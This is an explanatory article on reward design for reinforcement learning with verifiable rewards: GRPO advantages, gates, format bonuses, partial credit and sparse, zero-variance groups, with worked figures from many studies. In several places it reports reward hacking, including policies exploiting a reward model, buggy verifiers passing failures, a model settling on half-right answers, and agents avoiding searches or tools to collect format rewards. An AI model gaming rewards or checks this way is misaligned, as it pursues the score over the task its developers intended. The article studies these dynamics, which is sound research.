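# Format bonuses, partial credit and gates in verifiable rewards for training language models

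## How a program's score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own answers. A program gives each answer a numerical score, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RLVR after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. It has become a central approach to training models for complex reasoning, according to *MInTRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods.

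In the simplest version, the score is 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise. Many developers also reward other things, such as putting the answer in a required layout or getting part of it right, and set conditions that an answer must meet to score any points. Each addition changes which answers the training favours and can easily make it favour the wrong ones.

### One round of training

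Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Sampling one token after another produces a complete answer, or *rollout*, and two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ. A program called the *verifier* checks each rollout and returns a number, the *reward*. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model generates several candidate solutions to one question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and the update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

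Verifiers can be ordinary software. Mistral describes two in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from the box where the model had to put it, normalises the notation and compares the result with a reference answer, so that two ways of writing the same expression both count. For code, it runs the model's program on 20 randomly chosen tests, each limited to four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory. All rollouts for a prompt get the same 20 tests, which keeps the comparison fair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives other examples of verifiers, including a proof checker, a database lookup and the result of a game.

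None of these programs identifies which word the model should change. When a test suite fails a program, for example, that verdict can't be differentiated with respect to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a numerical reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains in its primer that the procedure samples answers, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well.

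### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. The useful quantity is how much better a rollout did than the model usually does on that prompt. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network to estimate this baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The *advantage* of rollout i, whose reward is r_i, is

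A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation (std) run over the rewards of the group.

In a group of four rollouts where only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a short formula for binary rewards. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With p = 1/4, this gives the same two numbers.

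The standard deviation above divides by G, whereas the derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from the version that divides by G − 1. With one correct rollout out of four, that version gives a standard deviation of exactly 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, so the correct rollout still weighs three times as much as each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation at all has larger consequences than the choice of version, because it rescales the update according to how much the rewards in a group vary. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no signal.

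GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as Fetanat (2026) notes in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* If a correct solution contains a clumsy detour, the detour is therefore reinforced too. For each token, GRPO divides the model's current probability for that token by its probability at the time of sampling, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the weights to increase the product, which means raising the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowering it if the advantage is negative.

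Two mechanisms limit how far training changes the model. GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so with a threshold of 0.2, raising a well-scoring token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself. Mistral dropped this penalty for *Magistral*, on the grounds that the model drifted a long way even with it and that keeping the copy used too much computing power.

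### A reward with several parts

The binary reward is a special case of a more general one. Write y for a rollout and R(y) for its reward:

R(y) = g(y) × [b + w × s(y)]

The *gate* g is 1 if the rollout meets some condition and 0 otherwise. Every rollout that passes the gate receives the *format bonus* b. The score s measures how good the answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and its weight is w. If s can fall between 0 and 1, a rollout can earn *partial credit*. Setting b to 0 and w to 1, with the gate always open and s limited to 0 or 1, gives the binary reward.

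Suppose the question asks for both solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which are 2 and 3, and the prompt requires exactly two numbers between a pair of answer tags. The gate checks for the tags and the two numbers. The score s is the share of the two solutions that the answer contains. With b = 0.1 and w = 0.9, four possible answers earn the following:

| Answer | Gate g | Score s | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
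| 2 and 3, without tags | 0 | 1 (unpaid) | 0 |
| 1 and 6, in tags | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 4, in tags | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 |
| 2 and 3, in tags | 1 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |

The first answer is correct but scores lower than the second, which is wrong. If these four rollouts formed one GRPO group, the mean reward would be 0.4125 and the advantages, from top to bottom, would be about −1.04, −0.79, +0.35 and +1.48. The update would penalize the correct but untagged answer more than the wrong one. It would also make the half-right answer more likely, because its reward of 0.55 is above the group's mean.

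There is a practical reason to accept the odd ranking. The verifier has to find the answer before it can check it, and free text doesn't mark which numbers are the answer. Correct answers in the wrong layout are common enough to matter. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that models often ignored the required format on a set of competition mathematics problems. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised the measured scores by as much as 10 percentage points. A developer can write a verifier that accepts more layouts, as the Tulu 3 team did for that evaluation, or use a gate to train the model to keep to the required one.

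Mistral used these values of b and w for *Magistral*. A rollout that broke any of the layout rules got 0 and was not graded further. One that followed them all got 0.1, and a correct answer added 0.9. Code had to pass all 20 tests to count as correct, so there was no partial credit. Outside the formula, Mistral added 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were in the same language, and subtracted up to 0.1 for answers close to or over the length limit.

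AgentScope's tutorial *Countdown Reinforcement Learning (RL)* uses a graded s for a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It sets s to 1 / (1 + error), where the error is the distance between the model's result and the target, and w to 1 minus the format bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, a result that misses the target by 1 would earn 0.55, the same as the half-right answer in the table. But it is less clear here in what sense the answer is half right, because a near miss may come from an expression that has almost nothing in common with a solution.

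### The reward and the goal

The developer in the toy example wants a model that can solve quadratic equations, but training maximises R(y), which is only a *proxy* for that goal. A model might start out never finding a correct solution and never using the tags. If training teaches it to use the tags every time, its average reward rises from 0 to 0.1, exactly as the reward function specifies, even though it still cannot solve a single equation.

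How far a proxy can depart from the real goal depends partly on what computes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for training chatbots, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and the policy being trained can learn to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a case in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the trained model's results on competitive programming problems got worse. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used programmed rules instead of neural reward models.

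A programmed verifier has no learned preferences to exploit, but it is software and has bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* understates the problem when it concludes that the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct. Fetanat found two bugs in an audit of the code-scoring program from the same study. For one collection of programming problems in the training data, the scorer stored the tests as text and never ran them. For a benchmark used in evaluation, it defined the function containing the tests but never called it. These defects could only turn failures into passes, and Fetanat discarded the three models that had trained on rewards from the faulty scorer. The audit also recorded a time limit in the algebra software that could cause correct mathematical answers to count as wrong.

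The case for programmed verifiers is still good, but I think it is narrower than it first appears and rests on a developer being able to read the rule, test it on known wrong answers and repair it.

### How the method developed

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but its rewards still came from a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. Its developers kept the usual training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. They trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion version stayed at 93.5%. Adding the reward model's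 score to the verifier's did not improve GSM8K results and made them noisier. The reward also included a rule about form, a 10-point penalty for any rollout that reached the length limit without finishing.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed in January 2025 with a far larger effect. DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. A short template told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The reward, as *DeepSeek-R1* gives it, had two parts:

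Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy part checked the final answer, and for mathematics it was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The format part rewarded enclosing the reasoning in its tags. Unlike in the gated formula, the two parts were added with equal weight, and neither depended on the other. A wrong answer in the right format could therefore receive half of the maximum reward, compared with a tenth under Mistral's scheme. A right answer without the reasoning tags could also receive half, provided the verifier could find it.

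Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored rollouts. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking, although the reward included no term for either change.

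The model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the results on code. The researchers accepted the lower results to make the reasoning more readable.

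R1-Zero used the format reward alongside the accuracy reward throughout training, so it is hard to say how much the format reward contributed to the model's improvement. Two months later, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) removed it and gave a reward of 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 for everything else. With a suitable prompt, the untrained base model already produced the layout much of the time, and it soon learned to do so reliably. The layout still mattered because the verifier looked for the answer between the tags, so an answer outside them scored 0. In the general formula, the developers had set b to 0 and kept the gate.

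By 2026, researchers had extended the method beyond single answers to models that call tools and act in an environment over many steps, according to *MInTRL*. In this setting, the verifier checks the outcome of the task, but a rollout can go wrong at any earlier step.

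## Sparse rewards and groups that teach nothing

An agent that must get twenty steps right, with an 80% chance on each, succeeds on about 1% of its attempts. A binary reward gives the other 99% zero. A reward that is zero on almost every rollout is called *sparse*. Sparsity depends on the model as well as the scoring rule, so the same answer check can be sparse for a small model but give frequent rewards to a large one.

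Sparse rewards are a particular problem for GRPO because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal. In such a *zero-variance group*, the advantage formula gives 0/0, which implementations set to 0. The group then adds nothing to the update except the pull towards the reference copy, if training uses a reference copy.

### How likely a zero-variance group is

Let p be the chance that one rollout for a given prompt is correct, and G the size of the group. GRPO samples the rollouts independently, so all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the probabilities add up:

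P(zero variance) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. The chance that all 8 succeed is negligible. Doubling the group to 16 only lowers the chance of total failure to about 85%.

| Success rate p | All 8 fail | All 8 succeed | Zero variance, G = 8 | Zero variance, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | about 0 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
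| 0.10 | 43.0% | about 0 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.90 | about 0 | 43.0% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The formula treats a group the same way whether all its rollouts succeed or all fail, but the consequences differ. When they all succeed, the model can already solve the problem, and the main loss is the compute spent on sampling. Only the all-fail groups are a symptom of sparse rewards. The model still has something to learn from those prompts, but the groups provide no training signal.

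The rate p is the success rate on a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts in the formula can be badly misleading. Suppose a model solves half of its training problems 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%, for which the formula predicts almost no zero-variance groups of 16, but 85% of the groups would actually have zero variance.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) recorded a milder case of this in *Sharpen Without Search*. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. The run was small, with 300 steps of two prompts each and 16 answers per prompt. Of the 600 groups, 234 (39%) had zero variance. If every answer had had the same chance of success, equal to the run's average, fewer than 2% of groups would have had zero variance, so many of the problems must have been too easy or too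 hard for the model.

### Measured rates

Other studies report rates for quite different tasks and don't all count the same thing. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) counted only all-fail groups. More than 35% of prompts produced no correct rollout in their GRPO runs on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The most extreme figure comes from medicine. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about heart problems. A second language model judged each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers used these judgements to calculate how a pass-or-fail score would have treated 6,000 training answers, in 1,000 groups of six. It would have rewarded 21 answers (0.35%), so at least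 979 groups would have received all zeros. One answer with 92% of the available rubric points would have received nothing. The team never trained a model on this score, so the figure shows how strict the score is but not how training on it would have gone.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as better search queries, using groups of eight. Their binary reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared in the top ten results. All eight rewrites scored zero in 18.34% of groups, which the researchers present as evidence of sparsity. But with the untrained rewriter, only 6.5% of groups contained both successes and failures. If the two figures describe similar groups, every rewrite must have succeeded in roughly 75% of them. That is plausible,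 because searching with the original question already finds the answer in the top ten 83% of the time. The binary reward was therefore hardly sparse, and it was uninformative here mostly because the task was easy.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on retail customer-service tasks in which the software tools sometimes fail. An agent that didn't finish a task could still earn up to 0.3, in proportion to how many of the required actions it had carried out. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variance in their rewards. The agent probably failed every attempt at most of these tasks, since the reward for a finished task already varied with the length of the episode and the number of repeated calls. In part of the training, the researchers also blocked every route to a solution so that the agent would learn when to stop, and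 no score for completed tasks can separate the rollouts there.

### The case for denser rewards

A *dense* reward takes many values, as the share of tests that a program passes does, so eight failed rollouts will rarely all score the same. This restores the variance. Whether it also helps the model depends on where the new updates push it, and the argument that they push it towards success needs three premises:

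1. Failed rollouts differ in quality.
2. The score ranks them correctly.
3. A model that keeps climbing this ranking eventually reaches rollouts that succeed.

Failures often differ in quality. An agent that carries out nine of ten required actions has usually done better than one that carries out none. But in some tasks, one failure is no better than another. For example, a wrong password with seven of its eight characters correct is no better than any other wrong password if the guesser can't use the partial match without being told about it.

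GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A meaningless difference in reward can therefore cause a full-size update, so the reward needs to rank responses correctly even when their scores are close.

In the query-rewriting experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced the binary reward with a graded one based on how many useful passages the search returned and how high they ranked. They reduced the reward for rewrites that dropped important words or were badly formed. The share of groups with some variance in reward rose from 6.5% to 41.4%. The trained model then found the answer in the top three results 71.94% of the time, compared with 67.96% for the model trained on the binary reward. Searching for the original question scored 71.91%, so the model trained on the graded reward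 did about as well as it would have without rewriting the query.

The researchers then added a rubric score to the reward. They had asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades, and a language model applied the resulting criteria during training. The share of groups with variance hardly changed, at about 44%, but the success rate in the top three rose two points to 74%, so most of the gain must have come from what the score measured rather than from more variance.

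Ahmadi and colleagues also found large differences between rewards that all gave partial credit. Their own two formulas for combining judgements on separate criteria raised accuracy on held-out heart questions from 36.2% to about 50%. A weighted sum with fixed weights reached 39.6%, and a single overall grade from the judge reached 41.2%.

### Climbing towards success

Clay and colleagues tested whether the climb ends in success, using two tasks small enough for them to measure the success rate directly. One was to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. The sparse reward required the exact quotation and deducted something for extra text. The dense reward was

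r = 1 − D/n

where D is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two texts.

The other task was a single problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The goal is to count the integer pairs (x, y), with x and y between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors, so the solutions lie on two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both counts include the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The sparse reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 otherwise.

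For the dense version, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each rollout for five milestones. The first, starting a correct factorisation, earned 0.05, and the rewards rose to 0.25 for the last, subtracting the duplicate origin. All five together earned 0.6. The researchers gave later steps larger rewards because they worried that, with equal rewards, a model would settle for completing the early steps. The correct answer earned 1.0, and 118, the result of forgetting to subtract the duplicate, earned 0.6. They also deducted points for repeating steps without making progress and for leaving out the final answer box.

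The table gives the share of correct outputs before and after training.

| Task and model | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
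| AIME problem, same model with the answer suppressed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The dense reward made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B and on the AIME problem. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never shows at first. Every model that improved had started above zero, and those that began at 0.0% stayed there with either reward. For the quotation, one possible reason is that the edit distance between unrelated sentences mostly reflects their lengths and chance letter matches, so the ranking may be useless that far from the target.

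For the last row, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer. Under the dense reward, its average score then rose to about 0.6, but its success rate stayed at zero. A rollout earns exactly 0.6 for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones and then giving some other wrong answer. The model may have reached the highest score it could get without succeeding, which would be an example of partial credit drawing a model toward half-right answers.

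A low starting rate alone can't explain why the sparse run stalled on the AIME problem, where it rose only from 3.9% to 10.2%. The models and tasks differ, but Qwen2-7B started at a similar 3.5% on the quotation and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward, after about 40 steps without visible progress. The researchers built the dense reward by hand for one problem whose solution they knew, and they tested the model on that same problem. The experiment shows that partial credit can guide a model through a known solution, but not whether the model got better at other problems or whether anyone could write equally good milestones for thousands of them.

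### Starting from zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a model that never succeeds. They used a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. The prompt lists the connections and names the end of one arm, and the model has to give the path from the centre to that node. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with groups of five. The model produced no correct path, so it learned nothing from a plain binary reward.

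They then tried three methods that should cope better with rare success:

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step separately. It generates several continuations from just before the step and several from just after it, and the score is the change in how often they succeed.
- Progress Rewards does the same with continuations from a different model, the *prover*, and adds the result to the ordinary reward.
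- Best-of-N-aware finetuning trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts, which encourages it to vary its answers.

All three stayed at zero. The two step-by-step methods score each step, but they compute those scores from success rates. If no continuation ever succeeds, the rate is zero before and after every step, and so is every score. As a check, the researchers ran all the methods on a star with three arms of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. The model learned this task with every method.

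Progress Rewards still failed with stronger provers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried one that solved the hard graphs about 65% of the time and another that solved about 85%. These gave non-zero scores to roughly 50% and 60% of the steps, respectively, yet the trained model still never found a path, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained, so steps that helped the prover were of little use to the model. If so, the problem was how the scores ranked the steps, since they now varied plenty.

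At least for this model and task, the experiment rules out using step scores which depend on success to rescue a run that has no successes. It doesn't show that dense rewards fail in general, because it didn't test a score that compares the model's path with the correct one node by node. Such a score could have separated the failures without needing a single success.

### Remedies that leave the reward alone

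A denser reward can rank answers badly, so a developer may prefer to keep the binary reward. The simplest remedy for zero-variance groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, is to discard them. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does this and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which its developers call *dynamic sampling*. Each update then averages over a full batch of useful groups, whereas ordinary GRPO also includes groups whose advantages are all zero.

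The discarded rollouts still use computing power. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a share q of the prompts is useless, a developer has to sample 1/(1 − q) times as many. That is 1.6 times as many at the 39% in the mathematics run above, and about 13 times as many at 92%. Dynamic sampling also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets into the batch about once in 13 tries, and one with a rate of zero never does.

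Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, allocates rollouts more selectively. It samples eight per prompt, then two more at a time for prompts where all eight failed, until one succeeds or it reaches its sampling limit. In their experiments, this raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26%. When a group's rollouts still all succeed or all fail, AERO replaces the observed success rate with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. After eight failures, for example, it uses a baseline of 0.1, so every rollout counts as slightly worse than expected. The update can then discourage all eight, but it doesn't distinguish better failures from worse ones. AERO cut total training compute by about 48% with the same number of rollouts and equal or slightly better accuracy, largely because it also drops many uninformative rollouts before the update.

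Larger groups help less than the formula suggests because, as Bansal and colleagues note, the compute a group needs grows in proportion to its size. At a success rate of 1%, a developer needs about 104 rollouts on average to get one mixed group of 8, and about 108 to get one mixed group of 16. The larger group finds a success on more of the prompts, which helps when hard prompts are scarce, but it doesn't reduce the average number of rollouts needed per success.

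None of these methods helps if the success rate is truly zero, but easier training examples can. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard star graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones with the same binary reward and algorithm. They suggest that it picked up habits on the smaller graphs, such as following an arm to its end and then backtracking, which made a correct path on the larger graphs likely enough to sample. The transfer can be strong, since the prover that solved 65% of the hard graphs had trained only on the smaller ones.

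However, the easy examples have to exercise the right skill. Graphs with two arms of five nodes taught the model to explore two arms and then answer, while graphs with five arms of two nodes taught it to look up a single connection. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Which examples will transfer is hard to predict, but mixing all four kinds in equal parts also worked, so a developer may not have to choose. The researchers tested this only on star graphs, whose difficulty is easier to adjust than that of mathematics or programming problems.

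The remaining option is to show the model some correct answers before reinforcement learning begins. Clay and colleagues first used supervised training on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were the target quotation. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 0.0% to 42.8%, and the sparse reward then raised it to 100%. On the AIME problem, supervised training on the correct solution raised the rate from 3.9% to 26.6%, and the sparse reward then raised it to 85.9%. This is close to the 92.2% that the dense reward reached without supervised training, and the gap could be due to chance because each figure comes from 128 test samples.

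Supervised training can also help when the scoring program can't find a model's answer. Ahmadi and colleagues used it to teach their model the tags that separate its reasoning from its answer, because the base model didn't produce them reliably enough. But supervised training needs examples of the desired output. In the quotation and AIME experiments, those examples contained the answer that the model was rewarded for giving, which a developer won't have for a problem that nobody has solved yet.

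## Format bonuses and what they teach

A developer can teach a model to use a layout by making the layout part of the reward, instead of giving worked examples. This is common in training reasoning models and agents, and researchers call it a "format reward". But they use that name for several arrangements, and the differences affect what the model learns.

### A requirement, a bonus or a penalty

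A *layout requirement* fixes where the verifier looks for the answer, but meeting it earns no separate reward. The answer tags in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* were one example.

A format bonus rewards the layout of a response, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns something. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave a trillion-parameter model 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and another point for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller bonus of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer.

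A *format penalty* takes points away from a rollout that breaks the required format. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that gave −1 to mathematics answers that did this, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

| Scheme | Right, in layout | Right, not in layout | Wrong, in layout | Wrong, not in layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
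| Fan and colleagues | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues, strict version | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

For the two schemes with a bonus, the figures for a right answer outside the layout assume that the verifier can still find it. Fan and colleagues' scheme scores that answer far higher than a wrong answer in the correct layout. Tang and colleagues' scheme scores the two equally, and the strict rule scores the right answer lower.

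GRPO training is the same whether a developer adds b points to every well-formed rollout or subtracts b points from every malformed one. The first scheme makes every reward exactly b higher, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts the group's mean. The size of the bonus or penalty does matter, and so does the treatment of a correct answer in the wrong format. The strict rule is harsh in both respects, because such an answer loses the point for being correct and another point for its format.

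The developer also has to decide what counts as following the layout. Suppose a prompt asks for four tags, one at each end of the reasoning and one at each end of the answer, and the full bonus is 0.1. An all-or-nothing check gives the bonus only when all four tags are in place, while per-tag credit gives 0.025 for each one. *GuirlVG* (2025), a method for training models to find items on a screen, uses partial credit of this kind.

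| Tags in the rollout | All-or-nothing check | Per-tag credit |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All but the closing answer tag | 0 | 0.075 |
| Only the two answer tags | 0 | 0.05 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Per-tag credit is partial credit for layout, and it helps for the same reason other dense rewards do. If a model produces each of four tags 30% of the time, independently of the others, all four tags appear together in fewer than 1% of rollouts. About 94% of groups of eight would then contain no rollout that earns the all-or-nothing bonus, while the per-tag score would almost always vary within the group. But a rollout can earn three quarters of the per-tag bonus with an answer the verifier can't extract. The check must also confirm that each tag appears once and in the right order, or the model can earn the credit by scattering tags through its text.

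### Learning the layout without a bonus

The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* models used their layout without a bonus largely because of the prompt. It described the tags, repeated the instruction to put the answer inside them, and supplied the opening reasoning tag. Reinforcing correct answers then also reinforced the tags, since every rewarded rollout had the right layout.

This only works if correct answers in the right layout turn up often enough. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and is equally likely to follow the layout whether its answer is right or wrong. If it follows the layout in half of its rollouts, 10% of them earn the reward, and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one that does. If it follows the layout 2% of the time, 3% of groups contain a rewarded rollout. A format bonus would then help, because about 15% of groups would contain at least one well-formed rollout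 to reinforce.

A more tolerant verifier would help far more in this example. If it could extract the answer wherever the model wrote it, 83% of groups would contain a success from the start. Zeng and colleagues similarly recommend keeping answers checkable without imposing rigid rules on how the model writes them. However, a program that searches free text may pick up the wrong number or accept a rollout that mentions several candidate answers.

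*Open-Reasoner-Zero* used only Qwen2.5 base models, which already follow instructions well. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of synthetic text in their initial training. To test whether other models would learn as easily, they trained ten base models from several developers on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, using a binary reward and, for some of the weaker models, simpler prompts. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten, for example from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.3% to 18.6% for Mistral-7B. Models can therefore learn without a format bonus, even if they start out poor at following instructions.

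### When form competes with the task

Zeng and colleagues compared this default reward with their strict rule on two of the models. Under the strict rule, Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew longer early in training without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the required format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

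The researchers argue that the rule punishes a model for exploring, because many of its correct attempts are in the wrong layout. This explanation fits Llama well but Qwen less well, because Qwen already follows the format and should rarely incur the penalty. Something else may have caused Qwen's later decline.

A penalty had a different effect on an agent that searches for information. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer two questions at once by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Their software deletes the older context after each turn, so the model has to keep what it needs in a summary between tags. In one version, misusing the tags ended the turn and reduced the reward by 1 point.

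The model trained with the penalty learned faster but ended up worse. The test gave one point for each answer that exactly matched the reference, up to a maximum of 2. The model scored 0.466 (about 23% of answers correct) with the penalty and 0.709 (about 35%) without it. With the penalty, its context also peaked at an average of about 515 tokens instead of 640. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model trained with the penalty learned to write short, valid summaries that left out useful information.

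Both versions required a layout, since mismatched tags scored 0 even without the penalty. The experiment therefore shows only that the extra penalty hurt in this case, not that the model can do without a layout.

The version without the penalty also seems to have avoided searching for a while. At first, only about 55% of its actions were valid. Around step 150 it searched much less, yet its reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that fewer searches meant fewer chances to break the format, so it could score better without gathering enough information to answer both questions. After step 200 it searched more again, and its reward rose faster. A format requirement alone can apparently discourage useful actions for a time, and an added penalty may make it harder for the model to recover.

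Each turn is another chance to make a formatting mistake. If a model uses its tags correctly on 95% of turns, a rollout with two turns has no tag errors 90% of the time, but one with six turns only 74% of the time. A penalty for bad tags therefore partly penalizes taking more turns, even if the extra turns would have produced a better answer.

### The price of using a tool

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of this problem. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, to answer questions about long videos, starting with only a few frames from each. The model could request more frames from a particular part of the video, or the frame number at a given time. Each request had to follow a fixed syntax.

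When the researchers included a format reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. They attribute this to a "perverse incentive". The model could reliably collect the format reward by answering at once, even at random. Requesting frames might lead to a better answer, but it risked a syntax error that would leave the model with no reward.

A made-up example shows how large the bonus has to be for this to happen. Suppose that a model can either guess or use tools:

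- A guess is always well-formed and is right 25% of the time.
- A rollout that uses tools is well-formed 60% of the time, and a well-formed one is right 50% of the time.

A correct answer earns 1, a well-formed rollout earns a separate bonus b, and a malformed rollout earns nothing. The expected rewards are

Guess: 0.25 + b

Tools: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × b = 0.30 + 0.6b

Using tools gives a higher reward only if 0.30 + 0.6b > 0.25 + b, which simplifies to b < 0.125.

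| Format bonus b | Expected reward, guessing | Expected reward, using tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

Using the tools gives more correct answers than guessing in every row, but with a bonus of 1, the same size as the reward for a correct answer, guessing earns over a third more reward. A penalty for malformed rollouts has the same break-even point, by the equivalence above, so a bonus or penalty of 1 would be eight times too large here.

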